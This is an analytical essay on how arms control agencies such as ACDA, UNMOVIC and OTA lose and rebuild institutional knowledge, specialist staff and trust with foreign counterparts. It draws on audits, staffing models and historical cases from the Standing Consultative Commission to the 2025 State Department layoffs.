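Nobody can estimate λ for ACDA or UNMOVIC in this way. A shipyard builds many similar ships and records the hours each one takes. An arms control agency may finish a major treaty only once in several years, and a treaty that took longer than the last may have been harder to negotiate. Inspections are easier to count, but inspecting an empty warehouse and uncovering a hidden germ-warfare programme can hardly be counted as equal units of output.

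Forgetting probably happens outside heavy industry too. Darr, Argote and Epple followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, and found that unit costs there also fell with experience. Benkard noted that Lockheed retained much more of its experience from month to month than the organizations in earlier studies, including the pizza stores.

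Turnover also erodes knowledge in a ministry much as it does in a factory. Holum complained that the State Department preferred generalist diplomats on three-year rotations to technical experts. If everyone in an office serves three years and leaves without passing anything on, the office loses one thirty-sixth of its people each month. It therefore keeps about 97% of its knowledge from month to month (λ ≈ 0.97), close to the Lockheed figure. Half of what the office knew would be gone in about two years, even if nobody forgot anything. Good handovers would slow the loss, but a closed office has no new staff to receive them.

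Experience also transfers only partly from one task to a similar one. Lockheed built a shorter version of the L-1011 in the same plants as the original, yet Benkard estimated that only about 70 percent of the work overlapped, and he expected less overlap between entirely different aircraft. Inspectors who gained their experience in Iraq might face the same problem elsewhere. UNMOVIC warned that many of its lessons might not apply to future inspections, partly because later inspectors were unlikely to get the same power to go anywhere at any time.

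The comparison does not apply to knowledge of particular events. A factory that has lost the skill of building a plane can regain it by building more planes, but a lawyer who wants to know why negotiators chose a certain phrase in 1968 can't find out by negotiating another treaty. In the model's terms, new work adds nothing to this part of the stock, which survives only in records and in the memories of people who were there.

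That makes archives more important for policy work than for assembly lines. A sceptic could argue that if an agency's most distinctive knowledge concerns past events, and it kept good records of them, new staff might be able to replace the old by reading the files. One can roughly test this by asking what a capable newcomer could and could not do with the records of each of the three closed bodies.

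### The treaty lawyers' files

In 2013, Holum listed ACDA's general counsel's office among the parts of the agency that were probably irretrievable. He credited the office with an exhaustive documentary record of arms control negotiations and an unparalleled understanding of the terms of each treaty. When two governments read the same clause differently, lawyers can use such a record to check who proposed the wording and what each side said about it at the time.

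Holum thought a new agency could not recover the old office, which had the record and the lawyers who understood it in the same place. He did not claim that anyone had destroyed the papers. In 1999 the Arms Control Association's *'Not with a bang but a whimper'*, an editorial on ACDA's last day, said that the agency was moving to the State Department "lock, stock and barrel".

A newcomer with access to the files could learn from the drafts when a phrase entered the text, and from the minutes which delegation objected. The newcomer would find it much harder to tell why a delegation had dropped its objection, or whether both sides had left a term vague on purpose because they could not agree. An experienced lawyer would also know which few of the thousands of documents answered a given question, while a newcomer might search for weeks and still miss one.

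Some of this knowledge was held by particular people. Thomas Graham, ACDA's general counsel for many years, was on the team that negotiated the merger, as was Holum's deputy, Ralph Earle. Holum remembered the team as having a deep institutional memory. Graham could still tell the Senate about the agency's history in 2008, but occasional testimony from a retired official cannot replace the daily work of a legal office.

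ACDA's technical expertise faded more slowly than the model predicts for a complete stop. With λ at 0.96 and no new work, less than a tenth of one percent would have been left by the autumn of 2013. But Holum wrote then that it was "rapidly disappearing", so some must have remained. Arms control work had continued inside the State Department, and the United States had concluded New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. The absorbed staff could therefore keep practising, which a complete closure would not have allowed.

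The loss may have been harder to notice for the same reason. The 1999 editorial had already questioned whether the new office would retain ACDA's institutional memory, since its posts would attract career diplomats. Fourteen years later, Leon Ratz of Harvard's Belfer Center, whose study Holum quotes, found that diplomats were crowding out technical experts and that the department risked losing much of this memory. A warning given in advance is better evidence than a complaint made afterwards, but neither author measured how much knowledge had been lost.

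### The inspectors' archive

UNMOVIC left behind far more technical material. In June 2007, its archive held about 460 metres of paper files and a terabyte of electronic records (Kulish, 2007, *UN Weapons Inspection Team for Iraq, UNMOVIC*). The records dated back to 1991, UNSCOM's first year, and included floppy disks, video cassettes and satellite images. One spare office contained a Scud missile engine. The filing cabinets had combination locks and a guard stood at the door, because the files included missile blueprints, suppliers' names and the formula for the nerve agent VX.

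The UN therefore had to keep this memory from most of the people who might want it. Before it closed, UNMOVIC prepared a thousand-page-plus history of Iraq's weapons programmes and the inspections, and put an edited version on its website on 27 June 2007. Perricos told the UN Security Council that the editors had removed anything about technology, research or production that could help somebody develop weapons, as well as confidential names, including those of foreign companies, banks, countries and individuals. He said that the archive would be classified under the same rules.

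The public version explains how Iraq concealed its programmes and how the inspectors organised themselves, and it gives their advice for the future. It includes useful warnings for anyone designing a new inspectorate, for instance that both sides can exploit a vague mandate, or that demanding proof of a negative leads to unending inspections. But the editors removed the information an inspector would need to recognise a suspicious piece of equipment or trace a supplier, so a new inspectorate would need access to the restricted files.

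Even with full access, newcomers would miss some of what investigators learned about Iraq's weapons, because no single archive contains all of it. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group took over the search for weapons and carried out its own interviews and site visits. UNMOVIC saw the group's published report but never its supporting documents, interview testimony or details of site inspections.

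Reading an agency's files would not teach a newcomer how to question a witness. In its first years, UNSCOM received so much false information that its biological inspectors stopped simply verifying Iraq's declarations and began to work more like detectives. UNSCOM's files can show which statements turned out to be false, but they are less likely to explain why an inspector doubted an answer that looked plausible on paper, or how the team decided where to go next.

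The disposal of the archive began just as the people who knew it were leaving. Perricos's last working day was the day of the vote, and in mid-June the other staff had contracts only until 10 July, according to Kulish. The office stayed open until the end of February 2008, which left some time for sorting, but it is easier to decide which papers are sensitive with help from the people who collected them. A classification mistake can last, because outsiders can't easily challenge it when they aren't allowed to see the document.

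### OTA's public reports

OTA's published work has survived in the most accessible form. It was written for Congress and the public, and anyone can read it in Princeton University's online archive without a clearance or a letter of permission. The reports show how OTA framed a question, what evidence it used and how it set out options for Congress.

The archive also includes material on the office itself. Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995) traced OTA's origins as the new Republican majority was preparing to close it. He showed that the complaint about OTA duplicating other agencies' work predated the office. He also explained why OTA had so little independence. Critics in the early 1970s feared that technology assessment would be used to regulate industry, and some called it "technology harassment". Its sponsors responded by stressing the information it would give Congress.

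In the House debate of February 1972, Representative Delbert Latta objected to a committee report on the bill that called OTA's governing board a "policymaking body". He did not want an outside office making policy for Congress. John Davis, who was managing the bill, agreed at once that the words were badly chosen and promised that the office would have no such powers. A new director who read this history would understand why members of Congress might react badly to an office that told them what to do.

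OTA's records are enough to reconstruct its purpose and imitate its products, but they would be less help in running the agency. Its reports give the results of months of work with committees and outside contractors, without showing which contractors had missed deadlines or which committee aide had to approve a change of scope. New staff could learn this only on the job, and they would be working with different committees and contractors. Much of the technical content is also out of date, since the last reports are from the mid-1990s.

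Of the three bodies, the sceptic's case is strongest for OTA. The office worked mainly in public and relied heavily on outside experts, so a good successor could probably produce decent reports without any contact with the old staff. Nobody has tested this, because Congress has never restored the office's funding.

### Who can still explain the files

UNMOVIC's security precautions suggest that documents can carry a great deal of know-how. Hans Blix, its former chairman, warned Kulish that the archive had to be handled carefully because states or groups seeking weapons might use it. There would have been little reason to lock up weapons recipes if they were useful only to the people who helped write them. But a nerve agent recipe is most dangerous in the hands of a trained chemist, and an inspection file is likewise most useful to someone who has already inspected something similar.

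A revived body would therefore get more out of its archive if it hired people from neighbouring fields. A lawyer who has worked on other treaties could make sense of ACDA's files much sooner than a recent graduate. Holum wrote in 2013 that the expertise and procedures built up under the Chemical Weapons Convention made it much simpler to begin removing Syria's chemical weapons. The people working on Syria had written procedures and colleagues who already knew how to use them.

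Former staff can fill some of the remaining gaps, but only for a limited time. Paper in a good archive lasts for centuries, but fewer people can explain it each year. An UNMOVIC inspector who was 40 when the commission lost its mandate in 2007 would now be 59 and might well be able to return and train others. An OTA analyst who was 40 when that office closed in 1995 would be about 71. A negotiator who was 35 when governments completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 would be 93, so a new arms control agency would have to rely on the files for most questions about those talks.

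## Specialists with security clearances

A revived arms control agency could recruit a few people who had worked for the old one, but would have to train most of its staff itself. Many would need to be subject experts with a security clearance, which is permission to see and use classified information. A chemist without a clearance can't read the intelligence about a suspected nerve agent plant, so they can't help decide whether the plant breaks a treaty. Even after Congress votes to fund a specialist's post, the agency may need years to fill it with somebody as good as the person who left.

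### From recruit to independent expert

The agency first has to find candidates. The law that created ACDA, as amended, makes this easier by letting the government appoint people with "special technical expertise" outside normal civil service competition. That power passed to the Secretary of State in the merger. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004), managers used it extensively, sometimes apparently to hire generalists. Ordinary hiring rules alone therefore can't explain the slow recruitment Holum complained about in 2013.

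The recruit then needs a clearance. Investigators look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and officials decide whether to grant access. In official figures from late 2024, the fastest 90 percent of new top secret cases took roughly eight months on average, though the wait has varied a lot over the years. The State Department runs its own investigations, so its times may differ. Recruits can do unclassified work while they wait, but some will take another job.

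After that, a newcomer learns by working with experienced colleagues, partly outside the office. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2021) urged the State Department to lend as many officers as possible to the arms control staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the President. Arms control experts there learn how domestic politics affects a treaty and practice negotiating. Holum thought a generalist could hardly master the subject in a three-year posting, so an apprenticeship probably takes at least three years.

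A fully trained specialist can lead a delegation or contradict another department's expert without asking a senior colleague first. In 2004, the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control still employed the main American negotiator of the Chemical Weapons Convention and several members of the team that had negotiated START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They had learned to negotiate in talks that lasted months or years. The inspectors reported that such talks had ended, so a person hired in 2004 could hear about them from colleagues but couldn't practise in a similar negotiation.

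### How long it takes to fill an office

As an illustration, suppose that an office starts with nobody, loses 10 percent of its staff each year and hires 15 people at the end of each year. If *N*(*t*) is the number of staff after *t* years, then

$$N(t+1) = 0.9\,N(t) + 15$$

which gives

$$N(t) = 150\,(1 - 0.9^t)$$

This model has the same form as the forgetting model, with people in place of experience. The office has 61 staff after five years, 98 after ten and 103 after eleven, so it takes about eleven years to grow from zero to 100, not counting any clearance delay. Growth slows because a larger office loses more people. At 100 staff, ten leave each year, so the 15 recruits add only five.

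The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Hired each year | Staff lost each year | Years to reach 100 | Largest size it can approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8% | 10 | 188 |
| 15 | 10% | 11 | 150 |
| 15 | 12% | 13 | 125 |
| 15 | 15% | never | 100 |
| 30 | 10% | 4 | 300 |

With an eight-month clearance delay, the office takes about eight months longer to reach 100 people able to do classified work, or somewhat more if recruits give up waiting. That is a small part of eleven years. Faster clearances would help, but hiring more people or losing fewer would help more.

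Experience takes longer to recover than headcount. After eleven years, only about 40 of the 103 staff would have worked in the office for five years or more. If the old office had stayed at 100 people and lost staff at the same rate, it would have had 59 people with that much experience. The new office would need about sixteen years to match that.

Doubling recruitment would fill the office in four years, but nobody in it would then have five years' experience there. Each year, 30 beginners would also arrive with few experienced colleagues to teach them. In this example, every recruit is a beginner, but a real office could hire some people from weapons laboratories, the armed forces or universities. UNMOVIC's roster of trained outside experts was one way to keep such people available.

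### Two research agencies that had to restaff

In 2019, the US Department of Agriculture moved most of the jobs at two of its research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. The Economic Research Service studies farming and food markets, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture funds agricultural research. Most of the employees told to relocate left instead, so the department had to restaff both agencies.

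GAO audited the results in 2022. At first, the research service produced fewer major reports and the institute took longer to process grants. About two years after the move, headcount and output had largely recovered at both agencies. But most of the staff were new and had less experience there than their predecessors. Anyone hired after the move could have had only about two years' experience at the agencies by 2021, however fast the agencies hired.

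Two years is much shorter than eleven, mainly because neither agency had closed. Both still had their budgets, mandates and some experienced staff, and they could recruit economists and grant managers from a large civilian job market. An arms control office would have fewer candidates and have to wait for clearances. Output is also easier to restore than judgement, and a count of reports doesn't show whether new authors made mistakes that older colleagues would have caught.

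### ACDA's experts before and after the merger

People who wanted to abolish ACDA still wanted the government to keep the agency's experts. The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, written after the 1994 election, argued that the government could make better use of their expertise without the agency. It suggested that ACDA's nonproliferation experts could staff a new bipartisan commission. This plan assumed that they would still be working at ACDA when it closed.

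The threat of closure began driving specialists out of ACDA about five years before the merger. Ledogar recalled in an ADST oral history that the best people started to leave then because they "couldn't see a future" at the agency. Few people wanted its senior posts either, since the Senate might not have confirmed them.

The specialists who moved to the State Department in 1999 settled in better than many had expected, according to the department's Office of Inspector General. Five years later, its inspectors were impressed by the staff's skill and agreed with colleagues who called several of them "national treasures". But several senior career executives had lost their posts in 2000, when new assistant secretaries took over. Some had such specialised skills that the department struggled to find them other executive jobs, and it often gave them work below their rank.

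Holum blamed retirements, the departure of frustrated staff and slow recruitment for the loss of ACDA's technical expertise by 2013. In *Organizing for Arms Control*, Ratz (2013) argued that the merger had weakened the government's ability to analyse arms control problems, and recommended reviving an independent agency. In the passages Holum cites, Ratz attributed part of the loss to there being fewer senior posts, with a growing share going to diplomats. Holum added that the department left technical experts to draft talking points and answer questions while diplomats led the negotiations.

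The inspectors had found nearly the opposite in 2004. The Bureau of Arms Control then had 80 civil service posts and only two Foreign Service officers (career diplomats) working in Washington. The inspectors thought two was too few and urged the bureau to recruit more. Diplomats therefore can't have crowded out many of that bureau's experts in the first five years after the merger. If they did so later, it most likely began with the reorganisation of 2005 and 2006.

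### The reorganisation of 2005 and 2006

In July 2005, Rice announced the merger of the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, as the inspectors had recommended. The department also enlarged a third bureau, which checked whether countries were keeping their treaty commitments. The changes affected 440 employees.

Dean Rust, who had worked for ACDA and the State Department for more than 35 years, described the reorganization in the Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*. The new bureau opened on 13 September 2005, a day after the department finished consulting Congress, with no employees in three of its offices. Four political appointees then chose the acting heads of its twelve offices. For five offices, including those dealing with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with Iran and North Korea, they chose people who were not among the bureau's career civil servants, passing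 over several with more than 20 years' experience. Rust wrote that many experienced officers soon left.

Rust had reason to be angry, since he had been acting deputy director of the office that dealt with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He retired two days after the panel announced its choices, so he wasn't there for most of what followed. But GAO's *State Department* (2009), an audit of the reorganisation, supports much of his account. The panel worked in near secrecy, and none of its members had managed such a change before. Eleven employees asked the department to suspend the reorganisation until it had a proper staffing plan. The department added a career official to the panel and went ahead.

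GAO compared the staffing of the three old bureaus in October 2004 with that of the two new ones in November 2008:

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff positions | 440 | 434 |
| Contractors | 30 | 40 |
| Senior executives, both services | 27 | 20 |
| of whom civil servants | 21 | 13 |
| of whom Foreign Service officers | 6 | 7 |
| Staff one rank below senior executive | 64 | 80 |
| All higher-ranking staff | 91 | 100 |

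The total hardly changed, but it includes vacant positions. Over the same period, vacancies rose from 10 to 17 percent of civil service posts and from 17 to 28 percent of Foreign Service posts. The number of filled posts, excluding contractors and people on loan from elsewhere, therefore fell from roughly 320 to 285, or about 11 percent.

The figures support the complaint about diplomats only at the top rank. Foreign Service officers' share of the senior executive posts rose from 22 percent in 2004 to 35 percent in 2008, almost entirely because the number of civil servants at that level fell. One rank lower, civil servants gained 19 posts and diplomats lost three. But a few posts can matter a great deal, and Rust reported that the department had reserved the leadership of the offices dealing with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA, Iran and North Korea for Foreign Service officers.

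Diplomats had little reason to want these jobs. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 percent of Foreign Service officers in the nonproliferation bureau were promoted each year, compared with 40 percent in the regional bureaus. The merged bureau promoted only two Foreign Service officers between 2006 and 2008. The department risked keeping civil service experts out of jobs that no diplomat wanted by reserving posts for diplomats. The merger had put ACDA's experts in a department that mainly rewarded other skills. In the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Holum wrote that grades and promotion prospects determine whether an organisation can attract and keep people with rare technical skills.

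### What the audit could not measure

In fiscal year 2006, 12 percent of the merged bureau's full-time civil servants left, compared with a departmental average of about 8 percent. In a bureau with about 220 civil service posts, the difference is only about nine people. Others can probably cover for nine people who leave from across a bureau, but if all nine leave the same office, they can take most of its knowledge with them. State Department officials told GAO that the office overseeing the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had lost 9 of its 14 staff because of the reorganisation, and that this loss limited its ability to monitor the IAEA's technical aid programme.

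GAO also found that only 5 of the 24 office directors and special representatives from the two merged bureaus were still in the department's arms control and security bureaus in October 2008. If 12 percent had left each year, about 14 would have remained. The comparison is rough, because some of the 24 were special envoys or diplomats who would have moved on anyway.

None of this measures expertise directly. The department said it wanted to retain experienced staff but set no target, so GAO could not tell whether it had succeeded. The number of higher-ranking staff rose from 91 to 100, but rank is a poor measure of expertise, since a new office head may have known less about nuclear safeguards than the last one. Some staff who left brought their knowledge back as contractors. Of the 38 contractors working for the two bureaus in 2008, 7 had been on the old bureaus' staff in 2004.

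If the department had made an inventory of staff knowledge and skills in 2004 and again in 2008, it could have seen which subjects it had lost. GAO recommends such inventories in its general advice on mergers, so that the merging organisations can share what they know. Without these inventories, GAO had to rely on the opinions of senior officials, some of whom thought that expertise had fallen significantly in some offices. One official named three such offices.

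### Falling demand and hostile leadership

ACDA might have lost many of its specialists even if it had stayed independent, because the end of the Cold War reduced the need for them. The State Department Office of Inspector General described the Bureau of Arms Control's mission as "withering" in many ways. Its office for nuclear treaties with Russia had arrived from ACDA almost unchanged, ready to negotiate a START III treaty that never came. By 2004 the office had shrunk by half. The only nuclear treaty the United States had concluded since the merger was three pages long, whereas START ran to hundreds. American representatives who had once spent months at a time in Geneva now went for a few weeks a year. Some staff were embarrassed at how little they had to do, and some younger ones had left, apparently for more challenging work.

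Rust disputed part of this. He pointed to work on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons and on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. He thought the bureau's leaders said they had too little to do because they were influenced by John Bolton, the treaty-sceptical under secretary from 2001 to 2005. Holum wrote that Bolton relied on people who shared his views and neglected other offices. If they are right, some of the fall in demand was a political choice. Rust also noted that all the inspectors came from the Foreign Service, which he thought made it harder for them to judge specialised work.

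Falling demand still best explains why the office that handled nuclear treaties with Russia shrank, since a large negotiating team could not have stayed busy without a treaty to negotiate. But falling demand does not explain what happened to the nonproliferation staff. The inspectors found them overworked in 2004, when they were helping to break up the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. A year or so later, the office that dealt with the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost most of its people. The reorganisation and the way its managers handled it explain that loss much better.

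Hostile leadership can't explain everything either. Senior executives lost their posts in 2000, before Bolton arrived. Holum was still complaining about disappearing expertise in 2013, under an administration he praised for negotiating New START. By then, some of the people who had joined ACDA in its busiest decades would have retired under any leadership.

The merger probably made the losses worse, though nobody has measured by how much. Experts would also have left an independent ACDA if a hostile President had appointed a hostile director. But ACDA had its own career ladder for experts, and a better director could have started hiring again. Inside the State Department, even a friendlier under secretary had to compete with diplomats for senior posts and work within a promotion system designed for diplomats.

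### The layoffs of July 2025

The State Department had already reshuffled its arms control bureaus four times since the late 1990s when it announced another reorganisation in April 2025, according to *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio planned to cut US-based staff by 15 percent and reduce the number of bureaus and offices from 734 to 602. He wanted to merge the two main arms control bureaus again, under one assistant secretary, and to give the under secretary above them several unrelated duties. He said a "bloated bureaucracy" stifled innovation and wasted scarce resources.

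A court held up the layoffs until the Supreme Court allowed them in July. The department then dismissed about 1,350 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025). The association's newsletter dates the layoffs to 19 July, but employees who described them said 11 July. The total covers the whole department, so the number of arms control specialists was much smaller.

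The layoffs removed the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team. In GAO's 2009 audit, one official said that three offices, including one with almost the same name, had lost a good deal of expertise in the reorganisation of 2005 and 2006. A retired official wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that the cuts also eliminated offices that handled disarmament talks and coordinated the response to nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea. A letter to Rubio from the Office of Rep. Garamendi cited reports of lost posts in nuclear testing, verification and chemical weapons.

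*July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American*, a Steady State article that strongly opposed the cuts, says the department gave general reasons for the reorganisation but no specific reason for cutting its disarmament staff. It suggests the motive may have been a dislike of arms control and of working through international bodies. The Arms Control Association wrote that the layoffs mainly hit offices the administration considered a low priority. Unlike in 2004, nobody seems to have argued that these specialists had too little to do.

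New rules made it easier to dismiss whole teams. Defense One (2025) reported that in June the department had divided its domestic offices into nearly 800 "competitive areas", which let it single out particular units or even individuals. Staff in a federal layoff normally compete for the remaining jobs within their area, so experience offers little protection when the area is a single small office that closes. Members of another closed office, which worked on the South China Sea, told NPR (2025) that they had expected to continue their work elsewhere in the department.

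The cuts also affected newer fields. A former official told Nextgov that the State Department had planned to build up its cyber bureau with staff from two science and technology offices, including AI specialists (*State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements*, 2025). The layoffs largely eliminated both offices before it could do so.

The retired official claimed that the government had nobody left who knew how to do this work. He was probably exaggerating, since his own office, which handled nonproliferation talks, had not been a direct target. It is unclear whether the department has rehired any of the dismissed arms control specialists. Rehiring them would be the quickest way to fill the jobs, because they already know the work, but each year more of them will settle into other jobs or retire.

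A physical scientist with more than eight years at the department had managed projects to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In The Foreign Service Journal (2025), the scientist explained that the office would stay on the organisation chart because a law had established it, but that it had lost virtually all its working-level federal posts. The department could refill those posts without a new law. A beginner hired in January 2027 would need eight months to get a clearance and then a three-year apprenticeship, and would be ready to work independently in about September 2030.

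## Trust with foreign counterparts

Arms control specialists do much of their work with regular counterparts in other governments, who decide for themselves whom to confide in. If a revived agency hires a new chemist, the foreign official who used to tell her predecessor things in private won't necessarily confide in her.

### What counterparts rely on

Suppose a customs officer abroad suspects that a shipment of chemicals is headed for a weapons programme. Before he can warn the American government, he has to know whom to call. He also needs reason to believe that this person can get the government to act and to keep any promise it makes him in return. If the tip came from his own country's intelligence service, he will want to know from experience that the Americans keep such information secret.

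Some of this trust is in a person. The officer may call one particular American because they have dealt with each other for years and he has found her discreet. Some of it is in her office, which gives her the authority to make commitments and has rules about who may see his information. If she retires, her successor inherits the authority and the rules but has to earn the officer's personal trust. The officer also has to judge whether American leaders want to stop such shipments and whether they have kept earlier agreements. Abolishing the agency breaks up the office and may scatter its people, but it doesn't change the country's interests or past record.

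An agency may not notice that it has lost this trust, because reports could keep arriving from abroad but be worse than before. Hatt (2001), drawing on some three years as a British commissioner of UNSCOM, wrote in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* that national intelligence services always share grudgingly with international bodies. If they don't trust the recipient, they may send nothing, or they may send a report with the useful details removed or a political slant added.

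### ACDA's standing abroad

Foreign governments had begun turning away from ACDA more than six years before it closed. The Stimson Center noted this in 1992 and linked it to the agency's falling status in Washington. Under Presidents Reagan and Bush, the most influential arms control advisers worked at the State Department, and by 1992 so did most arms control ambassadors. The department was also starting to take over coordinating support for American negotiators.

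A foreign diplomat could bypass ACDA and still respect its experts. They might keep secrets as well as ever, but the people who could make commitments for the government now worked elsewhere.

The Center did not say which governments had turned away, so its report does not show how large the loss was. But if its explanation is right, the 1999 merger probably did little damage to trust abroad. ACDA's staff moved to the department that foreign governments were already dealing with, and a foreign official could often keep calling the same person there. The departures of experienced staff after the 2005 reorganisation, and the layoffs of 2025, probably did these relationships more harm.

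### Regular meetings with the Soviet Union

The Standing Consultative Commission shows how officials from hostile states can come to deal candidly with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union created it in 1972 to settle questions about the SALT I agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The American commissioner belonged to ACDA.

*Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a paper from the CIA's files, describes how the commission worked. Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session or write to the other between sessions. In 1976 the commissioners were Sidney Graybeal for the United States and Brigadier General G. I. Ustinov for the Soviet Union, so each side knew whom to contact. Because the President approved the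 American instructions, Graybeal could speak for his government.

The rules also kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a secret hearing that was later declassified, Graybeal said that privacy let the two sides discuss a suspicious activity before outsiders decided that it was a violation and that the agreements were falling apart. The Soviets cared enough about privacy to raise it as a compliance issue. Yet Graybeal noted that neither commissioner could stop his own government from publishing, so privacy depended on both governments' restraint.

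The commission's handling of missile launchers shows the candour this allowed. Once the Soviet Union had 740 launchers on modern submarines, it had to scrap an older launcher for each one it added. Each side reported its progress at the start of a session. In 1975 American intelligence expected the Soviets to report being 6 launchers over the threshold. They reported 23, and American analysts then confirmed that figure.

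In 1976 the Soviets missed the four-month deadline for dismantling about 41 old launchers. They admitted it before the Americans brought it up, gave a date for catching up and agreed to hold back further submarines with replacement missiles until they had done so. Graybeal knew of no other Soviet violation of the commission's procedures. The columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the Soviets missed the new date as well and lied about it. Officials at the hearing conceded that the dismantling had been late, but said they had no evidence that the Soviets ever had too many working launchers.

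The Soviets may have confessed because they expected to be caught. The agreements limited launchers partly because launchers were easier for the United States to monitor than missiles. Still, a government that expects to be caught can also deny everything, and the Soviets could admit a delay in a private meeting without a public scandal.

The commission first met in May 1973 and spent its first year mainly on procedures for dismantling weapons. The Americans did not raise a compliance question until early 1975, and the Soviet admission about the launchers came about a year later. This suggests that a new office takes two to three years to develop this kind of working relationship when both governments want it to work, though the commissioners might have developed it sooner if a dispute had come up earlier.

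The relationship also survived a change of commissioner. Graybeal left in November 1976, and by 1979 his successor, Robert Buchheim, was telling the senators that the commission worked "rather well". He had reason to praise it, since the administration was asking the Senate to approve a second treaty, SALT II. But a former ACDA official who was critical of the next administration later gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times. His article, *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, said that by 1979 the commission had satisfactorily resolved eight American and six Soviet complaints. When he once asked one of the first Soviet delegates what he thought of the commission, the man said, "It is a crystal," and held out his palm as if supporting something fragile.

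### When the governments fell out

The commission survived under President Reagan but became much less useful. According to the former ACDA official, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered the American commissioner to use it only to accuse the Soviets, and forbade him to explore questionable practices with them. In 1985 Weinberger called the process "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that the two sides still signed agreements on reducing the risk of nuclear war during the commission's spring session that year, so the former official overstated his case when he wrote that it had been "essentially destroyed". But the commission alone could not keep the two governments talking seriously about violations. Duffy and Loukiantzev likewise concluded that it had resolved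 disputes productively except when political relations were at their most hostile.

The dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, shows what the commission could do in such a period. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence, and the Krasnoyarsk radar broke this rule. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) recounts that the Americans raised it in the commission in 1983 and the Soviets replied that it was for tracking objects in space. Under questioning there, Soviet representatives had to concede that it would do that job badly. The Soviets did not make the admission that mattered until September 1989, when President Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. By then, he wanted further arms treaties, and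 American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve one while the radar stood. The six years of meetings had given both sides a common understanding of the dispute, though they had not changed the Soviet position.

Later treaties had similar commissions, and START's reached a compromise with Russia eight years after ACDA closed. The treaty prohibited Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of long-range missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type. The United States could have called this a violation, but officials in the commission agreed that Russia would paint distinctive markings on the new launcher and attach a red box to the missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two types apart. The working relationship with Russia had evidently survived the merger. Podvig and Woolf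 attribute the outcome to an apparent American decision not to press the matter, which suggests that the governments' attitude mattered more than which agency employed the negotiators.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had a commission too, but the two governments were slow to use it. In 2013 the United States began complaining to Russia about a cruise missile that it believed broke the treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The commission first formally took up the matter in late 2016, and the United States first named the missile a year later. Unlike in the Krasnoyarsk case, the two sides never agreed on the basic facts, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Podvig and Woolf think that bypassing the commission made the dispute harder to settle, but they doubt that either government could by then have saved the treaty.

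### Iraq and the spying allegations

UNSCOM had to win the trust of both Iraq and the governments that supplied its intelligence, and pleasing one side could alarm the other. Hatt expected an inspectorate's intelligence analysts to keep informal links with the national services they came from, and saw that this could bring in fresh information. Iraq could see such links as espionage. Hatt also acknowledged that some countries may have wanted to exploit UNSCOM's unusual access to gather intelligence for themselves.

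In the later years of the inspections, Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States and barred its American staff from the country. In October 1998 it stopped cooperating altogether. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ* says Iraq obstructed inspectors from the beginning. Iraqi troops fired warning shots at them, officials confiscated UNSCOM's documents, and until 1995 Iraq insisted that its biological weapons research was purely defensive. The spying allegations therefore ended cooperation that had always been grudging. Trevor Findlay, a verification expert writing in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, called the allegations an excuse.

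UNMOVIC's designers tried to remove that excuse. A panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim had recommended that inspectors be United Nations employees, partly to make it harder for governments to plant agents among them. Hans Blix, the new chairman, promised that UNMOVIC would receive intelligence from governments but never give them any. Because critics had called UNSCOM culturally insensitive, the inspectors' training now included Iraqi history, culture and politics.

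The changes also had drawbacks. The Washington Institute warned that the Security Council had limited UNMOVIC's independence and seemed keener to supervise its chairman than to control Iraq. Some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control professionals off the staff, which Blix resisted. A government might also be less willing to share intelligence if it could expect nothing in return, though it is hard to tell whether this happened. Findlay complained that the United States had not supplied timely and reliable intelligence, but added that the United States turned out to have none.

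### What changed in 2002 and 2003

For almost three years the redesign did not get inspectors back into Iraq, even though the Council had offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good cooperation. In November 2002 the Council unanimously threatened Iraq with enforcement measures while American forces were gathering in the region, and inspections began within weeks. UNMOVIC's staffing and intelligence rules had been in place all along, so the new pressure best explains why Iraq let inspectors in.

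Once in Iraq, UNMOVIC got much better access than UNSCOM had. The government did not keep inspectors out of any site and caused little delay even when they arrived unannounced. But it stalled over surveillance flights and made it hard to interview scientists without government minders. Blix told the Council that Iraq was cooperating well on "process" but not on "substance", and he listed at least 100 questions it had not answered, many about anthrax and the nerve agent VX.

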